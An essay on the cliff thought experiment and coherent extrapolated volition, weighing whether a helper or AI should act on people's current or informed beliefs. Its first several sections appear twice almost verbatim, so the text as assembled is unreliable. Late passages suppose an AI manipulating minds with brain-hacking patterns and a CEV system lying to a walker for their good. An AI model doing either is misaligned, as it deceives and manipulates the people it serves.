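# The walking-off-a-cliff thought experiment: helping people by their informed preferences or by their current beliefs

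## The cliff case and three standards of belief

The walking-off-a-cliff thought experiment is about what it means to help someone who is mistaken. A person is walking home along a footpath and wants to get there alive. They have evidence that the path may end at a cliff, but they reason badly from it, conclude that the path is safe, and walk on. The path does end at a cliff, and someone nearby could step in. This helper has no reason to act if they go by the walker's current beliefs, since the walker wants to get home and thinks the path leads there, but they would stop the walker if they go by what the walker would want on learning of the cliff.

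Few people would hesitate to stop the walker. The case is useful because several different rules for helping lead to this same answer, but small changes to the story would make their answers differ. One helper might stop the walker because the walker is wrong about the world, another because the walker has thought carelessly, and a third because dying is bad for people whether they want it or not.

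The cliff case bears on artificial intelligence through coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, wherever their wishes would then agree. Such an AI would help everyone at once, and its designers would have to decide which beliefs it should go by. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, CEV does not simply act on people's present wishes because people may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. This list groups failings that the cliff case can separate. An ignorant walker lacks a fact, a biased walker draws the wrong conclusion from good clues, and a self-destructive walker may have made no mistake at all.

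### Beliefs, preferences and expected utility

A belief is a view about how things are, and it comes in degrees. Someone can be nearly sure that a path is safe, or think it a little more likely than not. A preference ranks the ways things could go. A commenter on the forum post *Oracle AI* uses the old image of map and territory, in which beliefs are a person's map and values are what that person wants the territory to be like. The walker's map is wrong, but they have an ordinary preference to get home safely.

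But people also have preferences about what to do, and these depend on what they believe. The walker prefers this path to turning back only as a way of getting home. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the same problem with a smoker who values smoking because of a false belief that it hardly affects health, and who would not smoke otherwise. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke. Preferences of this kind do change when beliefs change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, cites an earlier finding by the same authors that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

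The two things a helper might look at have standard names. In a research brief on preferences and AI, IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, defines revealed preferences as the desires people act on through their choices, and ideal preferences as the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. The walker's steps towards the edge reveal a preference for the path, although their ideal preference is to stop. Being rational and being informed are separate conditions, however, and a person can meet either one without the other.

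Suppose a notice at a gate warns that one of the five paths beyond it ends at a cliff, with nothing to show which one. The walker believes the notice and picks a path, but then reasons that perhaps one footpath in ten thousand in this country ends at a cliff, so the chance that this one does is 0.0001. The walker is wrong to keep using the figure for footpaths in general after learning something about these five. Given the notice and no other clue, the walker should put the chance at one in five, or 0.2.

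Say that getting home by this path is worth +1 to the walker, falling is worth −1000, and stopping is worth 0. Decision theorists compare risky choices by their expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. With *p* for the chance that this path ends at the cliff,

expected utility of walking on = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1000) = 1 − 1001*p*.

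Stopping is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so walking on is better only if *p* is below 1/1001.

If five walkers set out, one on each path, four get home, for +4 in all, and one dies, for −1000. The total is −996, or −199.2 per walker, which is what the formula gives at *p* = 0.2. A helper who stops all five spoils the evening for four people and saves the life of one.

Yudkowsky notes that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, and that the formalism alone creates some mismatch with how people really decide. But the exact figures don't matter much. If falling were only ten times as bad as getting home is good, the threshold for stopping would rise to one in eleven, and a 0.2 chance of falling would still be well above it. At the walker's own estimate of 0.0001, however, falling would need a utility below −9,999 before stopping became the better choice. Someone who valued their life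 highly enough would therefore turn back even on the bad estimate, so whether the walker's error is deadly depends partly on what is at stake for them.

### Three standards a helper could use

The walker's *current beliefs* are what they actually believe, even if they reasoned badly. If they put the chance of a fall at 0.0001, walking on is worth 1 − 0.1001, or about +0.9. A helper who judges by this standard lets the walker go on and must count stopping them as a small harm.

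*Evidence-supported beliefs* are what the walker would believe after reasoning correctly from the evidence they already have. They would put the chance of dying at 0.2, which gives walking on an expected value of −199.2, so the helper stops them. The correction is modest because it adds no new facts, and the corrected walker would still think the path was probably safe. They would turn back anyway, because a shorter way home isn't nearly worth a one-in-five chance of dying.

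*Full information* means knowledge of every fact that bears on the choice, including facts the walker has no evidence of. Because the path does end at the cliff, *p* is 1 and walking on is worth −1000.

Full information determines what would be best for the walker, but no actual helper has it. A helper can only estimate what is best from their own beliefs, which may be better than the walker's, and everyday talk about what someone "would want" usually relies on those beliefs. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice, so the helper brings lemonade, thinking the friend would want it if they knew everything the helper knew about the refrigerator. In the entry's condition for CEV, people are likewise imagined as knowing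 everything the AI knew, which is a weaker condition than knowing everything. A helper who came along the path yesterday in poor light and is 99 per cent sure of the cliff will value walking on at about −990, and will stop the walker. If the helper has mixed up two paths, they will stop the walker just as confidently and be wrong.

The standard of evidence-supported beliefs has its own difficulty, because we have to decide what evidence the walker has. In the story they read the notice, but they might instead have walked past it with their head down, or read it a month ago and forgotten it. Such a walker may have the evidence and fail to use it, or may lack it, and I doubt that the idea of evidence settles which.

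## The cliff case and three standards of belief

The walking-off-a-cliff thought experiment is about what it means to help someone who is mistaken. A person is walking home along a footpath and wants to get there alive. They have evidence that the path may end at a cliff, but they reason badly from it, conclude that the path is safe, and walk on. The path does end at a cliff, and someone nearby could step in. If this helper goes by what the walker currently believes, the helper would do nothing, because the walker wants to get home and thinks this is the way. If the helper goes by what the walker would want on learning of the cliff, the helper would stop them.

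Few people would hesitate to stop the walker. The case is useful because several rules for helping give the same answer here, but different answers if the story changes slightly. One helper might stop the walker because the walker is wrong about the world, another because the walker has thought carelessly, and a third because dying is bad for people whether or not they want to die.

The cliff case is relevant to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an approach to artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that a very capable AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, wherever their wishes would then agree. Such an AI would help everyone at once, and its designers would have to decide which beliefs it should act on. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing,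 explains that CEV does not simply act on people's present wishes because people may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. The cliff case can separate some of these failings. An ignorant walker lacks a fact, a biased walker has good evidence of the fact but draws the wrong conclusion, and a self-destructive walker may have made no mistake.

### Beliefs, preferences and expected utility

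A belief is a view about how things are, and it comes in degrees. Someone can be nearly sure that a path is safe, or think it a little more likely than not. A preference ranks the ways things could go. A commenter on the forum post *Oracle AI* describes beliefs as a person's map and values as what that person wants the territory to be like. The walker in the cliff case has a false belief and an ordinary preference, which is to get home safely.

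But people also have preferences about what to do, and these depend on their beliefs. The walker prefers this path to turning back only because they think it leads home. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the same problem with a smoker who values smoking because they falsely believe it hardly affects health, and who would not smoke otherwise. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help this person to smoke. Preferences of this kind do change when beliefs change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences.

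The two things a helper might look at have standard names. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, defines revealed preferences as the desires people act on in their choices, and ideal preferences as the desires they would have if they were rational and informed. The walker's steps towards the edge reveal a preference for the path, while their ideal preference is to stop. But being rational and being informed are separate conditions, and a person can meet either one without the other.

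Suppose a notice at a gate warns that one of the five paths beyond it ends at a cliff, but nothing shows which one. A walker reads the notice, believes it and picks a path, then reasons that perhaps one footpath in ten thousand in this country ends at a cliff, so the chance that this one does is 0.0001. The walker's mistake is to keep using the figure for footpaths in general after learning something about these five. Given the notice and no other clue, the walker should put the chance at one in five, or 0.2.

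Say that getting home by this path is worth +1 to the walker, falling is worth −1000, and stopping is worth 0. Decision theorists compare risky choices by their expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. With *p* for the chance that this path ends at the cliff,

expected utility of walking on = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1000) = 1 − 1001*p*.

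Stopping is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so walking on is better only when *p* is below 1/1001.

If five walkers each take a different path, four get home, for a total of +4, and one dies, for −1000. The sum is −996, or −199.2 per walker, which matches the formula at *p* = 0.2. A helper who stops all five saves one person's life and spoils the evening for the other four.

These numbers are only a model. Yudkowsky remarks that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so the formalism itself differs somewhat from how people really decide. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If falling were only ten times as bad as getting home is good, the threshold would rise to one in eleven, and 0.2 would still be well above it. At the walker's own estimate of 0.0001, falling would have to be worse than −9,999 before stopping became the better choice. Whether the walker's error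 is deadly therefore depends partly on how much they value their life, since someone who valued it highly enough would turn back even on the bad estimate.

### Three standards a helper could use

The walker's *current beliefs* are whatever they believe now, however badly reasoned. If they put the chance of falling at 0.0001, walking on is worth 1 − 0.1001, or about +0.9. A helper who uses this standard lets the walker go on and must count stopping them as a small harm.

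*Evidence-supported beliefs* are what the walker would believe after reasoning correctly from the evidence they already have. At a 0.2 probability of dying, walking on is worth −199.2, so the helper stops them. The correction is modest because it adds no new facts, and the corrected walker would still think the path was probably safe, at four chances in five. They would turn back anyway, because a one-in-five chance of dying far outweighs the benefit of getting home this way.

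*Full information* means knowing every fact relevant to the choice, including facts the walker has no evidence of. The path does end at the cliff, so *p* is 1 and walking on is worth −1000.

No actual helper has full information. Helpers have only their own beliefs, which may be better than the walker's, and people usually rely on those beliefs when they say what someone else "would want". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice, so the helper brings lemonade, thinking the friend would want it if they knew what the helper knew about the refrigerator. The entry applies the same kind of condition to CEV, which depends on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. This standard requires less than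 full information. A helper who came along the path yesterday in poor light and is 99 per cent sure of the cliff will value walking on at about −990, and will stop the walker. A helper who has mixed up two paths will stop the walker with the same confidence and be wrong. The helper's beliefs therefore give only an estimate of what full information would show to be best for the walker.

The standard of evidence-supported beliefs requires a helper to determine what evidence the walker has, which can be difficult. In the story, the walker read the notice. Suppose instead that they had walked past it with their head down, or had read it a month ago and forgotten it. They may have the evidence and fail to use it, or they may simply be ignorant because they never had it or no longer have it. The figures don't determine which description is right, so the helper has to decide before working out any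 chance.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's essay introduces volition with an example that uses boxes instead of a cliff. One of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. The helper knows that it is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A would not be helping him, and he describes the problem in four ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box. He would look back and wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he picked A only because he guessed that the diamond was in it. He would have chosen B if he had known the answer to a simple question of fact.

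Disappointment and regret cannot explain why it would be right to stop the walker, because a walker who falls will die too soon to feel either for long. If it is right to stop them, the reason must be what they wanted all along, or what they would have chosen had they known about the cliff.

Fred also differs from the walker in a way that matters for the choice of standard, because he has to guess. Nothing in the story points to box B, so correct reasoning would still leave him at even odds between the boxes. Only more information would help him, whereas the walker could have reached safety by thinking about the notice. The entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, also treats better information and more time to consider arguments as separate ways to improve a decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, similarly observes that CEV's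 references to knowing more and thinking faster presuppose accuracy and competence, both of which the walker lacks, while Fred lacks only accuracy.

### Variants in which the standards come apart

The table shows the value of walking on in six versions of the story. Stopping has a value of 0 in each, so a plus sign means that a helper using that standard lets the walker continue.

| Version | Current beliefs | Evidence-supported beliefs | Full information | Walker's mistake |
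|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | +0.9 | −199.2 | −1000 | Fact and reasoning |
| Wrong map, real cliff | +0.9 | +0.9 | −1000 | Fact |
| Careless walker, safe path | +0.9 | −199.2 | +1 | Reasoning |
| Careful walker, safe path | −199.2 | −199.2 | +1 | Neither |
| Known risk, worth taking | +200 | +200 | Depends on the facts | Neither |
| Walker who wants to fall | +200.8 | +200.8 | +1000 | Neither |

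In the version with the wrong map, there is no notice. The walker has a good, recent map that shows the path running safely inland, but a landslip last night cut the path off at an edge. Given this evidence, 0.0001 is the right estimate. The walker is wrong about the facts but has reasoned well. Their current beliefs match the evidence-supported ones, so by either standard they should walk on. Only the full-information standard gives the helper grounds to stop them. This is awkward for the view that helping is meant to repair bad reasoning. A helper who held that view would save the walker who ignored the notice but let the one who checked the map die, and it is hard to see why anyone should owe the careful walker less.

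Evidence-supported beliefs still have one practical advantage. A helper can correct the original walker by pointing back at the notice, whereas the walker with the map has to take a stranger's word that there was a landslip.

If the notice is back and the careless walker, who still puts the chance of a cliff at 0.0001, takes one of the four safe paths, they get home. Their belief that there is no cliff ahead is true, but they reasoned badly and were lucky. A helper who knows the path is safe has no reason to stop them, except to teach them to be more careful. A helper who knows only what the notice says should stop them, because that helper puts the chance of a cliff at 0.2. Both helpers want the same thing for the walker and differ only in what they know.

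A careful walker on the same path works out the 0.2 probability and turns back, giving up the +1 they would have gained by continuing. Their reasoning is sound and their estimate isn't exactly false, but they don't know that the path is safe. A helper who knows this would tell them so and encourage them to continue, so informed help does not always mean stopping people.

Luck also makes error in belief hard to measure. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that an AI system should at least not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences, with error measured against "an appropriate evidential standard". For forecasts it recommends scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if there is a cliff, 0 if there is none), so lower scores are better. On the path with the cliff, the careless walker scores 0.9998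 and the careful one 0.64. On a safe path, the careless walker scores almost exactly 0 and the careful one 0.04, so the worse reasoner gets the better score. Averaged over all five paths, the careless walker scores 0.20 and the careful one 0.16. The paper's rule sensibly concerns expected error, since a rule about error on a single walk would favour the careless walker four times out of five.

A walker can also know all about the danger and go on. Suppose the path runs along the edge, and the walker knows that one person in five who tries it in this fog slips and falls. The walker has a sick child at home, and getting there tonight is worth +500. The expected value of going on is 0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1000 = +200, so the walker goes, and makes no mistake in doing so. Going would be right at any risk below one in three. If getting home were worth only +1, as before, the walker would turn back,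 with the same knowledge and reasoning but different preferences.

Someone who knew every fact might know whether this walker will slip tonight. Walking on would then be worth either −1000 or +500, with no risk left to accept. If the slip is undetermined until it happens, even someone who knew every fact would put the chance at one in five, and the walker may go on under all three standards. But if the slip depends on a loose stone that the helper can see, the walker has accepted the usual danger of the edge without knowing about the stone, and would surely want to be told.

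The remaining walker parachutes from heights for sport and hopes to go over the cliff. They have read the notice, correctly put the chance of an edge at 0.2, and value going over it at +1000. Walking on is worth +200.8 on their own estimate and +1000 on full information. Under all three standards the helper lets them walk on, because the standards differ only in which beliefs the helper uses, and none of them changes what the walker wants. Arbital's entry briefly allows for such people when it says that bringing someone the orange juice they asked for is no help if the juice is poisonous, provided they are not trying to poison themselves.

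*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of information and paternalism, makes the same distinction in discussing John Stuart Mill's pedestrian on an unsafe bridge. Anyone who intervenes should follow the preference the pedestrian would have with full information, not their own view of what is good for the pedestrian. If the pedestrian's goal was to get wet, there is no case for intervening. When a helper cannot tell what a stranger wants, the paper suggests using beliefs about how often people would choose each option if they were informed, perhaps simply following the majority. Most people about to walk off a cliff have no parachute and would choose not to if they were informed, so the helper should stop the stranger.

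The arithmetic is the same for a walker who wants to die as for the parachutist, and many people will take that as a reason to distrust it. This objection is partly answered by the fact that the wish to die may itself rest on a mistake. Suppose the walker heads for the edge because a laboratory swapped their test results with a dying patient's. They are right about the cliff but wrong about their health. A helper who checked only their beliefs about the path would miss that error, but full information would correct it, since it includes every fact that bears on the choice. If the walker has made no such mistake about anything relevant, they are neither ignorant nor reasoning badly, and anyone who still intends to stop them needs a reason other than mistaken belief.

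## Extrapolated volition as an answer to the case

A helper who grabs the walker's arm goes against the walker's decision but can still claim to be doing what the walker wants. Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's *decision*, which is what they choose on their present beliefs, from their *volition*, which is what they would choose after certain improvements in their knowledge and thinking. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, which contains the diamond. Similarly, the walker's decision is to keep going, but their volition is to stop.

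People rarely notice the step from what someone wants now to what they would want if they knew more. The Fred who knows where the diamond is resembles the present Fred so closely that we just say "Fred wants box B" and don't mention that we are imagining a better-informed Fred. Likewise, "They don't want to walk off a cliff" describes a walker who has seen the edge, and who doesn't exist yet, though it sounds like a report about the actual walker.

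Knowing a person's volition doesn't settle how to help them. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred: advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Most of these have a counterpart at the cliff. A helper can shout a warning, lead the walker to the edge and point, hold them back, or fence off the path. Moving the diamond would be like putting up a bridge. Only the last option has no counterpart, because the fall would kill the walker before they could learn from the mistake. The volition to avoid the fall doesn't determine which of the other options is best, unless the walker also has wishes about being shouted at, held or fenced in.

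### The clauses of the definition

Extrapolating a person's volition requires specifying which improvements to imagine in that person. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for working out the improved person's wishes a *dynamic*, and he warns that naming a procedure doesn't make it work. One could give the same name to a process that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. For humanity as a whole, he defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up farther together, wherever those wishes converge.

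"Knew more" covers Fred, the original walker and the walker with the outdated map, because each of them would have chosen differently if they had known one more fact.

"Thought faster", which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better, applies to people who have the facts but haven't yet seen what follows from them. His example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would prefer, after another week's thought, a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. The original walker is also such a person, since they only had to think about the notice. Either clause is enough to save this walker, so the original case doesn't show which of the two a helper should rely on.

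The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts others and needs to be stopped. An AI that could look into Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

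The clause makes no difference in the original case, because the walker's wish to get home doesn't need correcting in this way. It would matter for a walker who knows exactly where the cliff is but is drawn to the edge by an impulse they detest in themselves. Under the clause, this walker's volition may still be for someone to hold them back.

Yudkowsky includes "grown up farther together" because people change one another. He doesn't want to imagine each person maturing alone in a padded cell, partly because he thinks social life contributes to niceness. The walker, though, would presumably see that they should stop even without company.

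The rest of the definition covers how to combine people's wishes and revise the procedure. The requirement that wishes converge doesn't matter here, because there is only one walker. But Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate them. The dynamic would determine which of his desires Fred wants counted before determining what his volition contains. A walker might resent anyone acting on a prediction of what they would want, and under this definition that resentment could affect the result.

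### Distance, spread and muddle

Some extrapolations are safer to act on than others. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of this safety, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find their own volition incomprehensible. In the cliff case, the distance between volition and decision is about as short as it can be, since the helper only has to point. If the helper's only evidence is the notice, they must explain why the figure for footpaths in general no longer applies, which takes a minute or two longer.

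Yudkowsky contrasts the boxes with a much harder question. He supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a good AI to look like. Fred would need years of learning before he could answer, and by then he might have changed so much that today's Fred would not recognise him. But today's Fred would still object to an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, whether or not he knows what a paperclip is.

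*Spread* is unpredictability in the volition itself. Someone might have a predictable 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody knows yet. Spread is different from danger. A walker who would certainly turn back at a one-in-five chance of a cliff has no spread in what they want, even though the path is uncertain. A helper who can't see whether a stranger is carrying a parachute does face a little spread, because Yudkowsky's definition includes unpredictability that comes from facts that are already fixed but unknown.

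*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. The ordinary walker isn't muddled. But in one version of the box story, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. A walker who shouts "don't talk to me about cliffs" but would be outraged if others let them fall is muddled in the same way.

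Extrapolation works slightly less well for the friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade than for the walker. The distance is short, since the friend would accept at once that the orange juice has run out. But this fact only rules out the juice, and the helper still has to guess that the friend would want lemonade instead. The friend might prefer water, or might have wanted the juice for a cake, so there is more spread than at the cliff. The extra spread does no harm, because the friend can turn the lemonade down and the helper could have called out from the kitchen to ask, which isn't possible with a walker one step from the edge.

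The two cases also differ in that the helper with the lemonade carries out a positive wish, while the helper at the cliff prevents something. Yudkowsky wants CEV to be cautious about "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, he thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Stopping the walker is a "no" of this kind, and it prevents very little else they might want to do.

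When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. This is sensible when waiting is safe. On the footpath, the walker falls if the helper waits, so a helper who declines to guess has in effect gone along with the walker's decision.

Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter rule than AI. He thinks a friend should extrapolate only as far as the other person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to run each other's lives in the name of helping. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for relationships such as parent and child.

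Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to a genie. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is deadly, Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. But the genie causes the death, whereas a helper on the footpath would only fail to prevent one, so we can't infer from the genie case what to do about a walker who has heard the warning and doesn't believe it.

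### From one walker to a very capable AI

Arbital's entry on CEV sets out the proposal as Yudkowsky later came to state it. According to the entry, a person who asks how to help people as well as possible without being a jerk, and then tries to make the answer precise, will end up at CEV. There are more steps on this route than the description suggests. Starting from the cliff, the argument needs something like the following premises:

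1. If the walker knew about the cliff, they would want someone to stop them.
2. Acting on this informed wish helps the walker, and acting on their mistaken decision does not.
3. People's decisions also go wrong through poor thinking, through desires they disown and through lack of contact with others, and correcting for these is help in the same sense.
4. Helping many people at once means acting on the wishes they would share after such corrections.
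5. A very capable AI could work out those wishes well enough to act on them, or could tell when it was unable to.
6. People who build such an AI should build it to help in this sense.

If all six are true, a very capable AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

The claim about what the walker would want is nearly certain for an ordinary adult, but much less clear for a baby crawling towards the edge. A baby has no idea of death, and it is hard to say which better-informed version of the baby would ask to be picked up. Yudkowsky raises the general problem that infants, extrapolated purely as individuals, might lack the moral and social complexity to want rescue as adults understand it. This is one of his reasons for starting from the combined volition of humanity instead of giving each person their own. The baby is then saved because adults' wishes count too, and they want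 the baby saved. So even when someone is heading for a cliff, helping them can't mean only doing what they would want.

The cliff case doesn't support the premise about helping many people, since it involves only one walker. It gives little support to the premise about what an AI could work out. The helper only needs to know that there is a cliff ahead and that the walker, like most people, doesn't want to fall. For CEV, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would approximate what would happen if someone added new knowledge to that mind, had the person think for a year, and looked at their opinions after fifty more years of growing up. Knowing what a walker wants near a cliff is no evidence that anyone could predict those results.

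Stopping someone once also differs in scale from acting for everyone from then on. Yudkowsky reduces this difference by treating CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that finds out what arrangement people would want, which might not be CEV. He guesses that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them. First aid is similar to catching someone's arm, but choosing the system that comes afterwards is a much larger job with no counterpart in the cliff case.

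### From a corrected fact to a changed mind

The most important premise is that changing how people think and what they want is the same kind of help as telling them about a cliff. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates a normative problem (what an AI should aim at), an epistemic problem (finding out what people want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic problem (the target may change over time). The cliff case raises only the epistemic problem, because nobody disputes that the walker should get home, and the walker won't stop wanting to on the way. An extrapolation that changes the person's wishes also raises the other two problems.

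In a variant without the cliff, the walker is on their way to rehearse with a brass band. A helper can predict that, after ten more years of reading and reflection, the walker would find the music tedious and wish they had spent these evenings learning Greek. It would be absurd to turn them back, yet the reasoning looks the same as in the cliff case, since an improved version of the walker would want someone to stop them. The difference is that the walker who hears about the cliff still wants to get home, so correcting their belief serves a desire they already have. Stopping them on the way to rehearsal would serve a desire to learn Greek that they would acquire only later.

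Yudkowsky wouldn't stop the musician either, because the extrapolation covers at least a medium distance, the walker would object, and Yudkowsky thinks CEV should set general background rules, not manage the details of individual lives. These reasons limit when to act on a volition, but they don't show that the musician's imagined later wishes give a helper as much reason to act as the informed wish not to fall.

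He gives one argument for treating the two alike, based on regret. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds directly, we would see Fred's regret after losing his hatred of Steve as similar to his regret after opening the wrong box. But a large enough change to a person's mind can make him approve of the change. If someone reduced Fred's pity instead of his hatred, Fred might regret having spared Steve. Regret is informative in the case of the boxes because Fred wanted the diamond both before and after he learned where it was.

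The best reply is that Fred's present wishes determine the direction of change. He wants to lose his hatred but not his pity. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and the AI checks that he would still want to stop hating after learning that such beings are a myth. This works well for Fred, who is sure what kind of person he wants to be, but less well for someone who is unsure. Yudkowsky accepts that such uncertainty could affect hundreds or even millions of a person's other decisions.

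Arguments raise a similar difficulty. In an example from LessWrong's entry, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations could dissuade them. An AI that looked for anything that would change this person's mind, however, might find patterns of rotating spirals that hacked their brain. The entry therefore uses standards that people would themselves endorse to separate valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. The cliff case needs no such standards, because anyone can check whether the cliff is there.

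One critic of CEV objects that it has no theory of what enables people to change their goals when they become wiser. The critic's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which should be easy to extrapolate because it has a clear goal, a planner, and a map that it updates from its sensors. Given an accurate floor plan of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it may set out to vacuum the Earth. However long it runs, it will never come to see clean floors as a small part of life, which is the kind of change people sometimes make.

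The vacuum cleaner also shows that the cliff case needs only a simple kind of extrapolation. If the machine is at the top of a staircase that is missing from its map, correcting the map makes it turn round. The helper works out what the walker would want in the same way, by keeping the walker's goal, correcting the walker's beliefs and seeing what plan results. Since this method works on a machine that can't become wise, its success with the walker doesn't show that anyone knows how to extrapolate a person towards wisdom. A defender of CEV can answer that Fred has wishes about his own wishes and the vacuum cleaner has none. The difference is real, but an AI would still need a model of Fred detailed enough to include those wishes.

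The same critic imagines an AI that works out what a much wiser version of someone would dream about at night, and then acts on those dreams. Nobody would trust it. The critic asks why an AI should be guided by desires and not dreams, since both happen in a mind. In the walker's case, a good answer is that they are walking to get home, so that wish explains and justifies their steps, whether or not they also dream of flying.

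Part of this answer carries over to other cases, because desires respond to facts and arguments in a way that dreams mostly don't. But some choices about what to consult are harder than the choice between desires and dreams. Arbital considers giving a vegetarian a pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them, and counts this as unhelpful. So an AI that went by predicted enjoyment would order the wrong pizza, even though enjoyment is a far better guide than dreams.

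The helper's mistakes can also carry over into the extrapolation. The critic imagines designers who are sure that the planets govern people's lives and build this belief into the simulated world where their imagined people grow wise. Those people will end up believing in astrology. A helper who has mixed up two paths makes the same mistake on a small scale.

### CEV as a target for AI

Some of these difficulties are reasons to delay CEV, and Yudkowsky's later position is that nobody should try it first. Arbital's entry describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident that they can align it on a complicated target. It recommends that the first superintelligence carry out limited tasks, and that CEV be something a project might agree on for its second. A CEV system would have an open-ended mission of its own, and even phrases like "know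 more" are complicated and depend on values. The builders might first need an AI that could learn what people mean by their instructions, and then instruct it to carry out CEV.

This is a judgement about order and difficulty. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for MIRI, the research institute where he works, Yudkowsky says he doesn't claim that any of the problems he discusses would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about having to succeed on the first critical try.

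Other critics object to the target itself. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that CEV makes all moral disagreement look like a product of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), they named the underlying assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and called it optional and doubtful. They still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from clashes between incompatible values. Better information might settle a disagreement over whether the path is safe, so the cliff case is a poor model for clashes of values.

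A defender can point out that CEV doesn't require people to converge. Yudkowsky allows that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent, and he says that in that case builders must not force an answer. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to prevent them from being turned into paperclips, but their tastes in pizza toppings would differ, so the AI should act on the shared wish and leave the toppings alone. This answers the objection that CEV presupposes agreement, but CEV might do very little if the critics are right about how deep disagreement goes.

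*Positive Alignment* likewise doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and it focuses on help AI systems can give now. It contrasts guidance users have consented to with goals others define or enforce on their behalf. Its model is the client of a doctor or lawyer, who benefits from expert judgement and keeps the final choice. This suits people who know they might be wrong and look for advice. The walker hasn't asked for advice, because they think the path is safe, and there may be no time to offer it. A defender of CEV can say that an account of help has to cover such people too. The walker could have agreed in advance to let others stop them in an emergency, but most people out for a walk have made no such arrangement.

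*Position* makes the most direct criticism. It describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because what people would want remains the only test of whether the AI has acted correctly. The paper proposes instead that an AI should aim at competence, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no wish can override. The two approaches differ on lies told for someone's good. Suppose the walker refuses to believe in the cliff but is terrified of bulls, and the helper falsely shouts that there is a bull ahead. A CEV system could tell this lie if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve. A system bound by the paper's constraints could choose its words and emphasis carefully, as an honest doctor does, but it couldn't lie about the bull.

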